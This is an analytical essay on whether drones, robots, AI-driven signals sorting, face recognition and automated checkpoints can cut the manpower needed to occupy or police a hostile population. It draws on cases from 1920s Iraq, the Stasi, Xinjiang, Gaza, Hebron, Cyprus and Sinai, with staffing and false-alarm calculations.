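Besides aircraft, the force included armoured car companies and battalions of Levies, who were locally recruited soldiers under British officers, according to Global Policy Forum's account. Browne's *Iraq Levies 1915-1932* puts the Levies at 6,199 in May 1922. Britain then gradually cut their units or transferred them to the new Iraqi army, so some of the saving came from Iraq taking over the cost. Meanwhile, a king, ministers and an Iraqi police force governed the country.

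The pilots also depended on British intelligence officers, called Special Service Officers, who lived in the districts, talked to sheikhs and paid informers. Without them, a pilot could hardly have known which of several mud-brick villages had sheltered the raiders.

Ground troops and bombing both had limits in the Kurdish north. In August 1922, before the RAF took over, a mixed column of imperial troops and levies went to drive out Turkish-backed fighters and had to retreat, according to the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1922*. The RAF later bombed the town of Sulaimaniya repeatedly to dislodge the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud. He left but came back, and the government regained the town only when ground troops occupied it in 1924.

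Air control could enforce a simple demand, such as paying a tax or handing over rifles, on a group whose leaders could make the others comply. It did so by punishing whole villages, including children and others who had done nothing. In a city of a million people, most of them strangers to each other, there is often no leader who can make the residents of a street comply, and bombing the street would destroy what the occupier is trying to govern.

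### Armed drones in Mali and Burkina Faso

Mali and Burkina Faso are the nearest modern equivalent. Both have military governments fighting jihadist insurgents, chiefly JNIM, an alliance linked to al-Qaeda. Burkina Faso received Turkish Bayraktar TB2 armed drones in 2022, and Mali received its first at the end of that year. The drones can circle for many hours and hit a vehicle with a guided bomb, which neither army could do before.

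Mali's biggest success came in November 2023, when the drones helped its army and Russian mercenaries from the Wagner group retake Kidal, a northern town that Tuareg-led rebels had controlled for most of a decade. The drones attacked while a ground column advanced, but the troops in the column had to occupy the town. In July 2024, rebels and jihadists attacked another column near the Algerian border and killed dozens of soldiers and mercenaries.

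Elsewhere the governments lost ground, and by most outside accounts both controlled less of the countryside in late 2025 than when they bought the drones. In Burkina Faso, JNIM fighters overran the army base at Djibo, a besieged northern town, in May 2025 and stayed for hours. In September 2025 JNIM began attacking fuel tankers on the roads to Mali's capital, Bamako, causing a shortage so bad that the government closed schools nationwide for two weeks.

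The drones' effect is hard to judge from these losses, which had several other causes. French troops left Mali in August 2022 and Burkina Faso in early 2023, and a United Nations force of more than 10,000 peacekeepers left Mali by the end of 2023. Coups had disrupted both armies. Massacres of civilians by soldiers and their allies gave the insurgents recruits, and drone strikes that hit markets presumably did too. The insurgency had already been spreading for years. Without drones, the two governments might well have lost more.

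There were also very few drones for the size of the area. Mali alone covers about 1.2 million square kilometres. With over 20 million residents, it would need more than 400,000 security personnel by the usual standard, several times the number it had. The case shows that a small fleet of armed drones does not make up for missing garrisons. It is much weaker evidence of what thousands of cheap drones and cameras could do. Burkina Faso's government evidently did not expect drones to be enough, because in late 2022 it set out to recruit 50,000 civilian volunteers to defend their home areas.

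### Sending a robot through the door

Many military writers conclude from cases like these that controlling a population takes manpower. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, makes the usual argument that machines can destroy targets very precisely, but political control requires occupying land and controlling those who live there, and "for that manpower is essential". The essay adds that AI is unlikely to match an experienced soldier's judgement, and that wars depend on a nation's will as well as its weapons. In Global Security Review's *Beyond the Body Count* (2026), Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer, makes the more practical point that uncrewed systems still need operators, mechanics, analysts and supply staff.

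The argument is convincing for aircraft but weak for robots in general. Bombers and armed drones fail at presence because they can only watch, threaten or kill. A robot that could climb stairs, open a wardrobe and hold a man by the arm would not have this problem, and political control does not require a human to do these things. The claim about judgement is not a safe basis for the argument either, since AI has been improving quickly, so the case for people depends on what robots can physically do.

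Robots have made the most progress in searching. In March 2024, Massachusetts state police sent a four-legged robot into a house on Cape Cod where a man with a rifle had barricaded himself. An operator steered it through the main floors and then found the man in the basement. He knocked the robot over, but it got up and followed him until he shot it. The police then used tear gas and arrested him. The robot may have saved an officer's life, and it did part of a job that would otherwise have taken several officers. But it was looking for an armed man, and finding a pistol under the floorboards or a phone sewn into a mattress requires hands that can take a room apart, ideally without wrecking the home, since the person who lives there may be innocent.

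Machines can disperse a crowd more easily than they can pick out individuals in it. Israel dropped tear gas from drones on protesters in Gaza in 2018, and a vehicle with a water cannon does not need a crew on board. But neither machine can go into a brawl and detain only the man with a knife.

Arrest is the hardest task for a robot. A strong enough robot could hold someone, but it would also have to sense how hard it was gripping, notice if the prisoner could not breathe, put on handcuffs, search the pockets and get everyone past an angry family in a narrow stairwell. If it fell on a child, residents throughout the building would turn against the force. Two teenagers could cover its cameras with a blanket, and a human team would then have to retrieve it.

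By late 2026 there was no good evidence that any police force or army could make arrests like this with robots alone. China's wheeled and legged police robots could give warnings, point and answer questions. Ukraine's ground robots still could not clear a building as infantry can, even though robots that could do so would save many lives. These limits are a reason to doubt current plans for holding a city with machines, but robots may learn the missing skills within a few years, so it would be premature to rule out such plans permanently.

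Robots could reduce the number of people needed well before the robots themselves can make an arrest. A patrol in a hostile city is large mainly because its members have to protect one another. In a hypothetical house search by twelve soldiers, four go inside, six watch the street, the roof and the back door, and two guard the vehicles. If drones watched the outside and a robot went through the door first, five or six soldiers might be enough at the house, plus a pilot or two somewhere safer, as long as help could still arrive quickly when a crowd gathered.

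## Gathering and sorting intelligence

Before soldiers can search a house, someone has to find out which house to search. This involves four jobs. The first is collecting signals and images, such as phone calls, text messages and camera footage, and the second is sorting them to find the few that matter. The third is recruiting human sources, who can report what no camera or microphone picks up. The fourth is following up on the ground, where people watch an address, question the neighbours or make an arrest.

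Tape recorders and cameras made intelligence easy to collect decades ago, but sorting it stayed slow because someone still had to listen to the tapes. AI saves the most labour in sorting.

### The Stasi's listeners

Before computers could help much, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed a large staff to watch the population. By the late 1980s it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the agency that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so the Stasi had 5.7 employees and 12 informers per thousand residents.

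The total of almost 18 is close to the planners' yardstick of 20 security personnel per thousand, but the two figures measure different things. Most informers had ordinary jobs and reported on the side. The Stasi faced no armed resistance, and its work included spying abroad and guarding buildings. East Germany also had a regular police force.

The Stasi department that tapped telephones had about 1,000 employees. Schmole's *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren* describes how its listeners in the 1960s wore headphones and wrote down conversations by hand. They had to replay tapes several times to separate political information from family gossip. Later recorders started automatically when someone lifted the receiver, but tape was scarce, so staff transcribed the calls in order to reuse it. Stasi officers in postal uniforms also filtered all the mail in East Germany's 15 letter-sorting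 offices, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the Stasi's files.

On one day in October 1978, a section of the telephone department tapped 14 lines between East and West Berlin. It recorded 783 calls, which yielded 33 useful pieces of information, including one about a planned escape to the West. The section had 28 employees in its final years. If it had as many in 1978, it handled about 28 calls per employee that day. At that rate, a million calls would have taken nearly 36,000 people a full day.

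### What software can sort now

Speech recognition software can now transcribe an hour of recorded speech in most widely spoken languages for less than a dollar. A simple search then finds every call that mentions a certain name or street. Searching for words like "bomb" misses careful people, who use code words such as "wedding" or "cake" instead. A language model can translate and summarise each conversation and compare it with the caller's earlier ones, so it might flag a man who has discussed three weddings in a month if nobody on the calls mentioned a bride.

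Face-matching software converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how far apart two lists are. If the distance is below a chosen threshold, it reports a match. Lowering the threshold reduces false matches, but the software then misses more of the people the police want. The best programs rarely make mistakes with good passport-style photographs, but a face under a cap, filmed at dusk from the top of a pole, is much harder to match.

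Israel's army has gone further than most in applying such tools to a hostile population. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's access the next month. An older program gave text messages in the West Bank a risk score. Earlier in 2025, the Guardian also reported that the unit was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations so that officers could ask it questions about the people they were watching.

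Using AI to sort millions of phone calls a day lets a force monitor everyone instead of a few hundred suspects. Most of this sorting does not replace anyone, because no army could hire enough people to listen to that many calls. It also produces many more leads, which people then have to follow up.

### False alarms among a million residents

The number of leads depends heavily on how often the software flags innocent people. In a hypothetical province of one million residents, 1,000 are active insurgents. Every month a program searches everything the force has collected and flags 90 percent of the insurgents and 1 percent of everyone else as suspects.

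The program therefore flags 900 insurgents and 9,990 innocent people (1 percent of 999,000). Only about 8 percent of the 10,890 people flagged are insurgents, even though the program is right about 99 percent of the innocent residents, because there are 999 innocent residents for every insurgent.

If following up each flag takes ten hours, the month's flags take 108,900 hours. One full-time employee works around 168 hours a month, so this requires about 650 people. The same calculation with other error rates gives very different results:

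| Innocent residents wrongly flagged | People flagged each month | Share who are insurgents | Full-time staff for follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50,850 | 2 percent | 3,030 |
| 1 percent | 10,890 | 8 percent | 650 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,899 | 47 percent | 113 |
| 0.01 percent | 1,000 | 90 percent | 60 |

Catching more insurgents would hardly change the workload, because a program that caught 99 percent of them instead of 90 percent would add only 90 names to the 10,890.

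AI could also do the first review. Suppose a language model reads everything on file about each flagged person, correctly dismisses 90 percent of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10 percent of the insurgents. That leaves 1,809 people, 45 percent of them insurgents, and reduces the follow-up staff to about 108. But each month's screening would then miss 190 insurgents instead of 100. The staff reduction may also be smaller in practice, because the model reads the same records that produced the first program's false alarms. Both may wrongly flag a taxi driver who phones dozens of strangers and parks outside a bomb-maker's house. If the review removed only half the false alarms, the follow-up would need about 345 people.

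The number of people needed also depends on what the ten hours per flag are spent on. If eight of them are desk work that AI can do, two remain for a visit. Checking 1,809 flags would then take 22 people if each visitor could go alone, but in a hostile city they probably could not. With eight soldiers per visit, it would take about 172 people, more than the 108 needed if one investigator spent ten hours on each flag.

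False alarms do not make mass screening impossible to staff. Even 650 people would be a small part of the 20,000 that the usual yardstick gives this province, and the Stasi had about 5,700 full-time employees per million residents. The worse problem is that many innocent residents would be investigated, about 113,000 of them at least once in a year if the errors fell at random. In practice the same people, such as taxi drivers, would probably be flagged repeatedly, and the force could learn to leave them alone. But an insurgent who had passed one investigation could then use that exemption.

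A government could lock up everyone the software flags without checking them first. China came close to this in Xinjiang, the far-western region where most Uyghurs live. According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a data system there flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to detention camps. This approach requires fewer investigators but more guards. After just the first month, the hypothetical province would need about 1,100 guards for 10,890 prisoners, assuming one round-the-clock guard post for every 50 prisoners.

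Killing suspects takes even less labour. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources said the army had found about 10 percent of a sample to be wrong, and officers often spent some 20 seconds on a name before approving an air strike. The army disputes this account and describes the program as a database for cross-checking information. If the 10 percent held for the whole list, the program wrongly marked 3,700 people, or less than 0.2 percent of Gaza's residents, which is far below the 1 percent rate of false alarms in the example. Even that lower rate would put thousands of innocent people on a list of targets, and a force that wanted to govern them would need to spend more than 20 seconds checking each name.

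### Baltimore's surveillance planes

Baltimore tested a system that could follow almost anyone outdoors. From May to October 2020, planes circled the city in daylight and photographed large parts of it once a second. A person showed up as little more than a single pixel, so the analysts could not recognise anybody. But they could find the dot of a person leaving a shooting and follow it, forwards or backwards in time, until it passed a street camera or number-plate reader that might show a face or a plate. The founder of the company that flew the planes had earlier worked on a similar system for tracing bombers in Iraq.

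Friedman, Heydari and Isaacs (2020) report in *Brief of the Policing Project as Amicus Curiae* that an analyst needed at least two hours to track someone through one hour of images. But the analysts saved detectives much searching by telling them which street camera to check and for what time.

The police also used the planes to learn about people nowhere near a crime scene. In one case, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother over two days and tracked visitors. In another, they followed a car over three days and listed 11 places where it stopped. An occupying force would value this kind of tracking even more than Baltimore's detectives did, because it shows who meets whom.

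The results were modest. By 20 August the planes had been overhead for only 117 of the 981 serious crimes they were meant to help solve, according to the Baltimore Police Department's *Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Pilot Program Mid Term Review* (2020). In a preliminary evaluation, RAND (2021) found that police solved cases still open after a day at a rate 7 percentage points higher when they had evidence from the planes, which suggests about 11 extra solved crimes in six months. The planes were not assigned to cases at random, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves.

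The police department's review raises the question of whether the planes reduced the hours of work per solved case, but does not answer it. The city ended the contract in February 2021, and a federal appeals court ruled that June that the programme was unconstitutional.

Software can now do much of the analysts' work of tracking people and vehicles in aerial footage, and a government that ignored privacy law could close many of the gaps in coverage by flying day and night. Police would still have to arrest the suspect where the track ends. They would also need a time and place to start tracking from. An explosion provides both, but in a hostile city a kidnapping or a threat may go unreported.

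### Has surveillance technology reduced police numbers?

China offers the best evidence because its police have bought so much of this technology. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 28,023 contracts between Chinese public security agencies and face recognition companies with news-based records of protests, demands and threats in each prefecture, an administrative area that is usually a city and its surroundings.

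The police bought more face recognition after unrest, so a simple comparison would show more unrest in places with more AI, even if the AI worked. The researchers instead measured how much weather that makes protests more likely raised unrest in prefectures with more or less police AI. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between places) in the stock of police AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result arose because well-run places bought more AI and also had fewer protests.

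Combining face recognition with high-resolution cameras cut the weather's effect on unrest by at least half, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest. This is consistent with sorting being the bottleneck. However, the estimate for AI alone is only borderline statistically significant, and the unrest was mostly of a kind that unarmed people take part in. Deterring someone from joining a wage protest is much easier than stopping an armed group.

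Police departments also hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying AI, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is the clearest evidence that surveillance technology can substitute for police. But total headcount may not have fallen, because a department can recruit fewer regular officers and take on more contract staff, as Chinese police forces often do.

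Xinjiang is evidence of the opposite, and it is closer to the case of a hostile population. After attacks by Uyghur militants, China declared a "war on terror" there in 2014. It filled the region with cameras, checkpoints and databases, but also hired huge numbers of police. The authorities advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year from the summer of 2016, roughly four for every thousand residents.

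*Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019) uses official recruitment documents to describe one of the most heavily policed regions in the world. Most of the new jobs were for assistant police, and they required little education but paid high salaries. In villages, one regular officer led up to three assistants, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State*. Most assistants worked in small neighbourhood police stations.

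Some of this hiring probably had little to do with staffing the technology, because well-paid police jobs also gave Uyghurs and other minorities a reason to side with the government. China was also trying to control daily life far more tightly than before, and might have hired even more people without the cameras. But the technology did not let it manage with fewer people than it had in 2014.

One objection is that these early systems created work that newer ones don't. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app behind Xinjiang's data system and found that officers used it to enter residents' details by hand, including their blood type and the colour of their cars. Thousands of police collected data this way, and the system then sent officers to investigate people it flagged. Newer software can read a number plate from video, transcribe an interview, fill in the form and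 link it to the person's other records.

The objection is convincing for clerical work, so Xinjiang's staffing in 2017 can't be taken as the minimum for 2026. It doesn't apply to the officers who knocked on doors, searched homes and took people to the camps. Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know how much of their time the assistants spent typing, so the possible saving is uncertain.

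### China's sixteen million informers

In *The Sentinel State*, the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's surveillance system depends above all on people. WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024) reports estimates of up to 16 million political informers, including students and taxi drivers. The upper figure is about 11 per thousand of China's 1.4 billion residents, almost the same rate as in East Germany.

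The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) gives Pei's estimate that China's main domestic security agency has about 100,000 secret police agents, far fewer than the 8.4 million China would have at the Stasi's ratio of agents to population. China also has about 2 million uniformed police, or 1.4 per thousand residents, a lower rate than the United States had in the early 1990s.

China's secret police can be small partly because ordinary police, employers, universities and party branches do much of the watching that the Stasi did with its own staff. China also had a network of informers before it had cameras. Pei gives more weight to these informers and institutions than to face recognition or satellite tracking. The technology surely helps a small agency keep up with its targets, but it is hard to say how much of the difference in size from the Stasi it explains.

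Pei's argument suggests that a foreign occupier would struggle to recruit informers. Pei told China Leadership Monitor that a government that buys Chinese equipment will see more of what its residents do, but that the equipment cannot give it the Communist Party's hold over ordinary people, which makes so many of them willing to inform. An occupier can offer money or travel permits, but its informers risk being shot by their neighbours, a danger that a Chinese student who reports on a professor does not face.

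Machines can do part of the work of recruiting informers. Software can search messages for people with debts, a sick child or a grudge against a local commander, and a chatbot could approach hundreds of them at once. But informers have to believe that the recruiting force will pay them, keep their secret and help if things go wrong. Most people would want to meet somebody before risking their lives on that belief, and the handler also needs to judge whether the informer is lying.

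### Can machines replace tips?

Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter developed an influential theory, in their work on Iraq and other conflicts, that the outcome of this kind of war depends on whether residents give the government information. The government is usually much stronger than the insurgents, and once it knows who they are and where they sleep, it can arrest or kill them. The insurgents therefore survive by hiding among residents, many of whom know who they are.

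A resident deciding whether to call a tip line weighs the benefits of government control, such as safety and working services, against the danger that the insurgents will find out. The government can make a call more likely by providing services, protecting people and making it safer to call. The insurgents can punish informers, or treat residents well enough that few want to inform.

Evidence from Iraq broadly supports the theory. Small reconstruction projects were associated with less violence, especially after 2007, when more American troops were living in the neighbourhoods. Residents gave fewer tips after foreign troops killed civilians and more after insurgents did. Insurgent attacks also fell where mobile phone coverage expanded, possibly because residents could report insurgents from home, because the Americans could listen to insurgents' calls, or both. If listening to calls helped,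 then machines were already providing some of the information that tips provide twenty years ago.

Machines can now gather and sort much more intelligence than before. Phone records can show that five men switch off their phones at the same time every Thursday, and cameras can show that they then enter the same building, so no neighbour has to take the risk of reporting them. The theory assumes that the government can get some information only from residents, and each new sensor makes this a little less true.

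Insurgents can avoid electronic surveillance by leaving their phones at home and planning an attack in a back room. An informer in the room knows what they intend to do, which is often impossible to tell from their movements. Israel had excellent surveillance of Gaza before Hamas attacked in October 2023. Rimer's *October 7 failure* recounts that dozens of Israeli SIM cards were activated in Gaza at the same time before the attack, and that senior commanders disregarded the warning. Many people blame Israel's neglect of human sources, but Rimer puts more of the blame on the commanders, who were convinced that Hamas did not want a war. An informer with the plan might have changed their minds, but they might have ignored the informer too.

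Tips also make the machines' flags much more likely to be correct. Suppose a caller says that insurgents have taken over a street where 200 people live, and 20 of them are insurgents. The program from the earlier example, with the same error rates, would flag 18 insurgents and about two innocent people. About 91 percent of the people it flagged would be insurgents, instead of 8 percent, because the tip had removed nearly all the innocent residents from the search. Machines can also check tips, some of which come from people who want the army to arrest a business rival.

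A force with good surveillance can therefore probably manage with far fewer tips than the Americans needed in Iraq, but it would struggle without any. False alarms can also reduce the number of tips. If soldiers question 10,000 innocent people every month because a computer flagged them, many of those people and their relatives will not call to report strangers carrying boxes into the house next door.

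## Controlling movement

Soldiers can question a suspect more easily on the road than at home, because he comes to them. Controlling movement also makes it harder for a resistance to carry weapons and messages. A checkpoint stops people on a road so that someone can examine them. A permit allows a named person to travel, live or work in a certain place. A barrier, such as a wall or the earth bank around Tal Afar, forces everyone to use the checkpoints. A watched zone is an area that people may enter only with permission, so guards have a reason to respond to anyone who enters without it.

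Permits and barriers do little without people to enforce them. The United Nations peacekeeping force in Cyprus, for example, gives farmers permits to work in the buffer zone between the island's two sides, but it depends on the local police to enforce them. In a strategic review, the United Nations (2017) called the permit system labour-intensive and estimated that only about 40 percent of civilian activity in the zone complied with its rules.

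### A van at a checkpoint

Suppose eight soldiers run a checkpoint on a road into a hostile city, and a van approaches. A barrier arm or a row of steel posts that rise from the road can make it stop without a soldier standing in front of it, which protects the soldiers if the van is full of explosives. Remote control may also prevent fatal mistakes. In March 2005, American soldiers near Baghdad airport fired on a car carrying a freed Italian hostage and killed Nicola Calipari, the intelligence officer who was bringing her home. Soldiers at a roadblock have a few seconds to decide whether a driver who keeps coming is confused or about to kill them, while an operator in a distant room is in no danger and can wait a little longer.

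The soldiers then identify the driver. A camera can read the number plate before the van stops, and face recognition or a fingerprint reader can identify the driver in about a second if he is on file. Software probably does this better than a tired soldier comparing a face with a worn photograph.

A computer can check a name against a list of wanted people almost instantly, but the list or the match may be wrong. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israel's face recognition system had picked out the poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint in Gaza. Soldiers held him for two days and, he says, beat him before letting him go. Even an accurate system cannot identify a resistance member who joined too recently to be on any list.

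Machines can do part of the search. A drive-through X-ray scanner can show a dense shape behind a door panel, and software can flag it, but someone still has to take the panel off. Finally, the soldiers release the driver or hold him. A machine can open the gate to let him through, but people have to make an arrest, for much the same reasons as in a house.

Machines could handle most travellers from start to finish, because most are innocent and go on their way. Soldiers would still have to be there at all times to search and arrest the others, since nobody knows when the next suspect will arrive. If machines took over the barrier, the identity check and the list, perhaps five of the eight soldiers would remain, two to search and three to protect them. Each post takes five people to staff around the clock, so the checkpoint would need 25 people instead of 40.

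A force could reduce the manpower it needs far more by not keeping soldiers at every checkpoint. Keeping eight soldiers on duty on each of ten roads takes 400 people, at five people per post. With cameras on all ten roads, the force would need two people at a monitoring desk and three mobile teams of eight to stop the vehicles that the software flags. Those 26 posts take 130 people. But then nobody searches the vehicles that the software doesn't flag, so a courier with a clean record can bring in a bomb. The teams also have to reach a flagged van before it disappears into the side streets, and too many false alarms would keep them busy with innocent drivers.

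### Cameras for soldiers in Cyprus

The clearest documented case of cameras replacing soldiers comes from Cyprus. Since the war of 1974, UN peacekeepers have kept Greek Cypriot troops apart from Turkish and Turkish Cypriot ones. The buffer zone between them runs 180 kilometres across the island and narrows to a few metres in the capital, Nicosia. *Electronic Eyes on the Green Line* (Dorn, 2014) describes how the UN force watched the zone with fewer and fewer people.

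The UN made the main troop cut before it installed the cameras, and did so for political reasons. In April 2004, Greek Cypriot voters rejected a UN plan to reunite Cyprus. The Security Council then reduced the force from 1,224 soldiers to 860, a size it reached by February 2005. According to Dorn, the UN wanted to show both sides that the peacekeepers would not stay forever. The Secretary-General also thought renewed fighting was increasingly unlikely.

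The force closed 15 of its 17 permanently staffed observation posts and replaced most of them with patrols, which rose from about 50 to 200 a day. Cameras helped in the most sensitive places, but the force installed its first six in the buffer zone only in 2008, three years after the soldiers had left, and they covered 1.5 of the zone's 180 kilometres. Dorn estimates that each post took eight soldiers, so closing 15 saved only about 120 of them, a third of the 364 positions that the force lost. The force also closed eight of its 12 camps.

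The force had managed with fewer people once before. In 1993 several countries withdrew their troops, and its strength fell from 2,040 to under 1,000. The number of permanently staffed posts fell from 51 to 21, with no cameras to replace them, and the force did not reopen the closed posts when new troops arrived. The Secretary-General warned that year that the force would not be viable with 850 soldiers, yet from 2005 it managed with 860. Evidently the force had been larger than it needed to be, so technology accounts for only part of the later reduction.

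The cameras were still useful. They covered the places where the two armies were closest, and a motion sensor highlighted any movement on an officer's screen. Turkish commanders used to deny that they had placed too many soldiers near an abandoned yellow car. After the UN showed them footage from 18 February 2008, they stopped doing it.

At another spot, a camera showed armed Greek Cypriot soldiers inside the buffer zone. The watch officer telephoned their army's liaison officer to complain, but the soldiers left only when a UN officer went there. The camera had replaced people in detecting incidents but not in responding to them. By July 2008 the UN force had 36 officers whose job was to talk to the two armies and settle incidents, and it kept troops on standby in case talking failed.

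Dorn estimates that a permanently staffed post costs about $170,000 a year, while a camera costs $15,000 in its first year and $160 a year after that. The $160 figure looks far too low. Lightning knocked out one camera, and the contractor took more than 100 days to repair it. Two of the six cameras were nearly useless at night because their locations were unlit. The comparison also leaves out the watch officer and the troops who respond. Still, a camera must cost much less than eight soldiers, and some cameras did not need anyone to watch them live. At one street crossing, a supervisor watched the night's footage in the morning and sent written complaints about small violations.

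This depended on calm between the two armies. Dorn doubts that cameras could have replaced the posts in the 1970s and 1980s, when the armies sometimes shot at each other and might well have shot the cameras too. Both sides recognised then that they needed UN soldiers between them to stop incidents from escalating.

### What happened when the money ran out

A shortage of money forced the UN to cut its force in Cyprus again in 2025. The force's spokesperson, Aleem Siddique, told Evripidou that it would run fewer patrols, respond more slowly and be more likely to miss incidents (*UNFICYP Downsized Due to Global Cuts in Peacekeeping*). He also expected the force to rely more on technological monitoring.

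In practice, the force also lost some of its technology. The United Nations (2026) reported in January that the force had 723 soldiers left and had flown only about 20 percent of its planned helicopter patrols between September and November. Ground patrols had to cover longer distances to make up for the missing flights. Recorded military violations rose only slightly, from 133 to 146 in about six months, but the force may have missed more of them because it was monitoring less.

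In February 2026 Turkish Cypriot police began restricting civilians' access to part of the buffer zone near the village of Pyla. The UN force responded with more patrols and a permanent deployment there, according to a July report by the United Nations (2026). The force had by then grown to 759 soldiers. Its proposed budget for 2026/27 would again cut troops, police and civilian staff, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Unficyp report budget cuts for a leaner force* (2026).

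The two armies have put up 98 surveillance towers along the buffer zone and cameras at 275 other sites. In *Resolution 2815 (2026)*, the UN Security Council condemned the unauthorised military surveillance systems but supported talks on using technology to remove soldiers from some positions. The talks had not produced an agreement by June 2026. The equipment might let each army post fewer soldiers along its line, but neither wants to withdraw first.

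### Why Egypt and Israel wanted soldiers in Sinai

Governments may also want soldiers for reasons that have little to do with how well they observe. The Multinational Force and Observers, a US-led force in Egypt's Sinai Peninsula, has monitored the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel since 1982. The treaty limits the troops each country may keep near the border. Gold's *Rebalancing International Forces to Safely Carry out Their Mission in Egypt's Sinai* (2016) reports that 24 American civilians did the monitoring and that the force's 1,700 troops mainly protected them. That is about 70 soldiers per observer, so replacing an observer with a camera could also remove the need for many guards.

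By 2015 the peacekeepers were in danger because Islamic State was fighting the Egyptian army in Sinai. A roadside bombing wounded six of them that September. *U.S. Forces in Sinai Ripe Pickings for Islamic State* (Aronson, 2015) reports that at a meeting in Rome in November, the force proposed to withdraw some 400 troops within six to nine months and use remote surveillance instead. Egypt and Israel refused. An Egyptian official said that a cut would "give jihadists the wrong message", according to *Egypt and Israel fight efforts to reduce peacekeeping troops in the Sinai*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post.

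Nothing in these reports suggests that Egypt or Israel worried about cameras missing a tank. Egypt saw the force as part of a relationship with Washington that brought it $1.3 billion a year in military aid. Israel wanted reassurance because an Islamist government hostile to it had ruled Egypt until 2013. *Avoiding an Epic Mistake* (Orion and Thompson, 2020) calls the American troops a "tripwire". A camera would only reveal Egyptian tanks, whereas sending them past American soldiers could also cause a serious quarrel with the United States. The soldiers therefore signalled American commitment far better than sensors could.

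The two governments had already objected in 2002, when the Pentagon wanted to cut its 865 soldiers in Sinai to a symbolic 27. After their protests, it cut fewer than a fifth of them, according to the Washington Institute.

The United States tried again in April 2016, telling both governments that it was looking for jobs to automate, according to the Jordan Times' *US reviewing Sinai peacekeeper mission, looks at automating jobs*. This time the force did shrink. It withdrew from ten outposts that spring and summer and moved its headquarters to the safer south, INSS's *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation* reports. The Washington Institute expected sensors to allow substantial troop cuts, although soldiers would still have to maintain the ground equipment and sometimes go out to observe.

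By May 2020 the force had 1,156 troops, about a third fewer than in 2015, and operated six camera sites alongside six staffed ones. The American contingent had fallen from about 700 to 454. The peace held, so the signal evidently did not require 1,700 soldiers. Orion and Thompson argue that further American cuts would wreck the force, partly because no other acceptable country could replace the American helicopters. They may be right about the helicopters, but Thompson used to command the force and Orion is a retired Israeli general, so both had reasons to value it highly.

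Neither Sinai nor Cyprus shows that sensors can control a hostile population. Sinai needed few observers because Egypt was responsible for holding the peninsula. Egypt had 88 battalions there in 2018, according to Orion and Thompson, although the Washington Institute had estimated in 2016 that there were fewer than 2,000 insurgents.

Seeing soldiers at a checkpoint every morning also gives residents some reason to believe that the occupying army will still be there next month. If cameras replace the soldiers, residents may conclude that the army is preparing to leave, even if the cameras work perfectly.

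### Face recognition in Hebron

Israel uses face recognition to control a population that does not accept its rule. In the part of Hebron that its army controls directly, about 33,000 Palestinians live alongside some 800 Israeli settlers. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes the checkpoints there, partly from soldiers' testimony. A system called Red Wolf photographs Palestinians as they enter a checkpoint and compares their faces with a database. A screen then shows a soldier whether to let the person through. If the system does not recognise a face, the soldier can link that face to an identity card, so the database grows as the system is used.

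Red Wolf takes over identifying residents who are on file and checking them against the list. The army has also tried to automate part of the response. In September 2022, Haaretz reported that the army had mounted a remote-controlled device above a Hebron checkpoint that could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The device could drive back a crowd with fewer soldiers on the street, but it could not search a bag or detain anyone.

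There seems to be no published count of soldiers at these checkpoints before and after Red Wolf, and Amnesty was studying human rights, not staffing. Estimates of the number of soldiers in this part of the city range from several hundred to about 2,000. Even 700 would be 21 per thousand Palestinian residents, roughly the ratio planners usually use. But many of these soldiers protect settlers and would have to stay even if every checkpoint were fully automated. Hebron therefore provides no evidence that the force has shrunk, but it is a poor test of how many soldiers one checkpoint needs.

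After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the army also resorted to a much cruder method, confining hundreds of Palestinian families in Hebron to their homes. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem reported that the army later let them out for an hour in the morning and an hour in the evening, three days a week. The army could have used face recognition to identify residents at the gate, but it kept nearly everyone inside under a curfew, which also takes soldiers to enforce. It may have wanted to punish residents or doubted that it could tell who was dangerous.

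Automation works more smoothly when travellers want to cooperate. In 2019 Israel opened biometric gates at Qalandiya, a large crossing between the West Bank and Jerusalem. NPR reported that Palestinian workers, who used to queue for a long time before dawn, could now get through in minutes. These workers wanted to get to their jobs, and anyone who caused trouble could lose both their job and their permit. The threat of losing a permit reduces the need for guards.

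### Identity screening in Myanmar

Myanmar's military government, which seized power in 2021 and is fighting a civil war, has extended identity checks well beyond checkpoints. Its Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System compares identity details with lists of wanted people. Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, says the system draws on household registers, travel records and hotel guest lists. Checking into a guesthouse can alert the police to a traveller. The government credits the system with more than a thousand arrests.

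This saves some police work, partly by moving it to civilians whom the police don't pay, such as hotel clerks who enter guests' details. It also makes travel much riskier for opponents of the government. Some of them presumably stay where they are, so the government limits their movement without having to arrest them.

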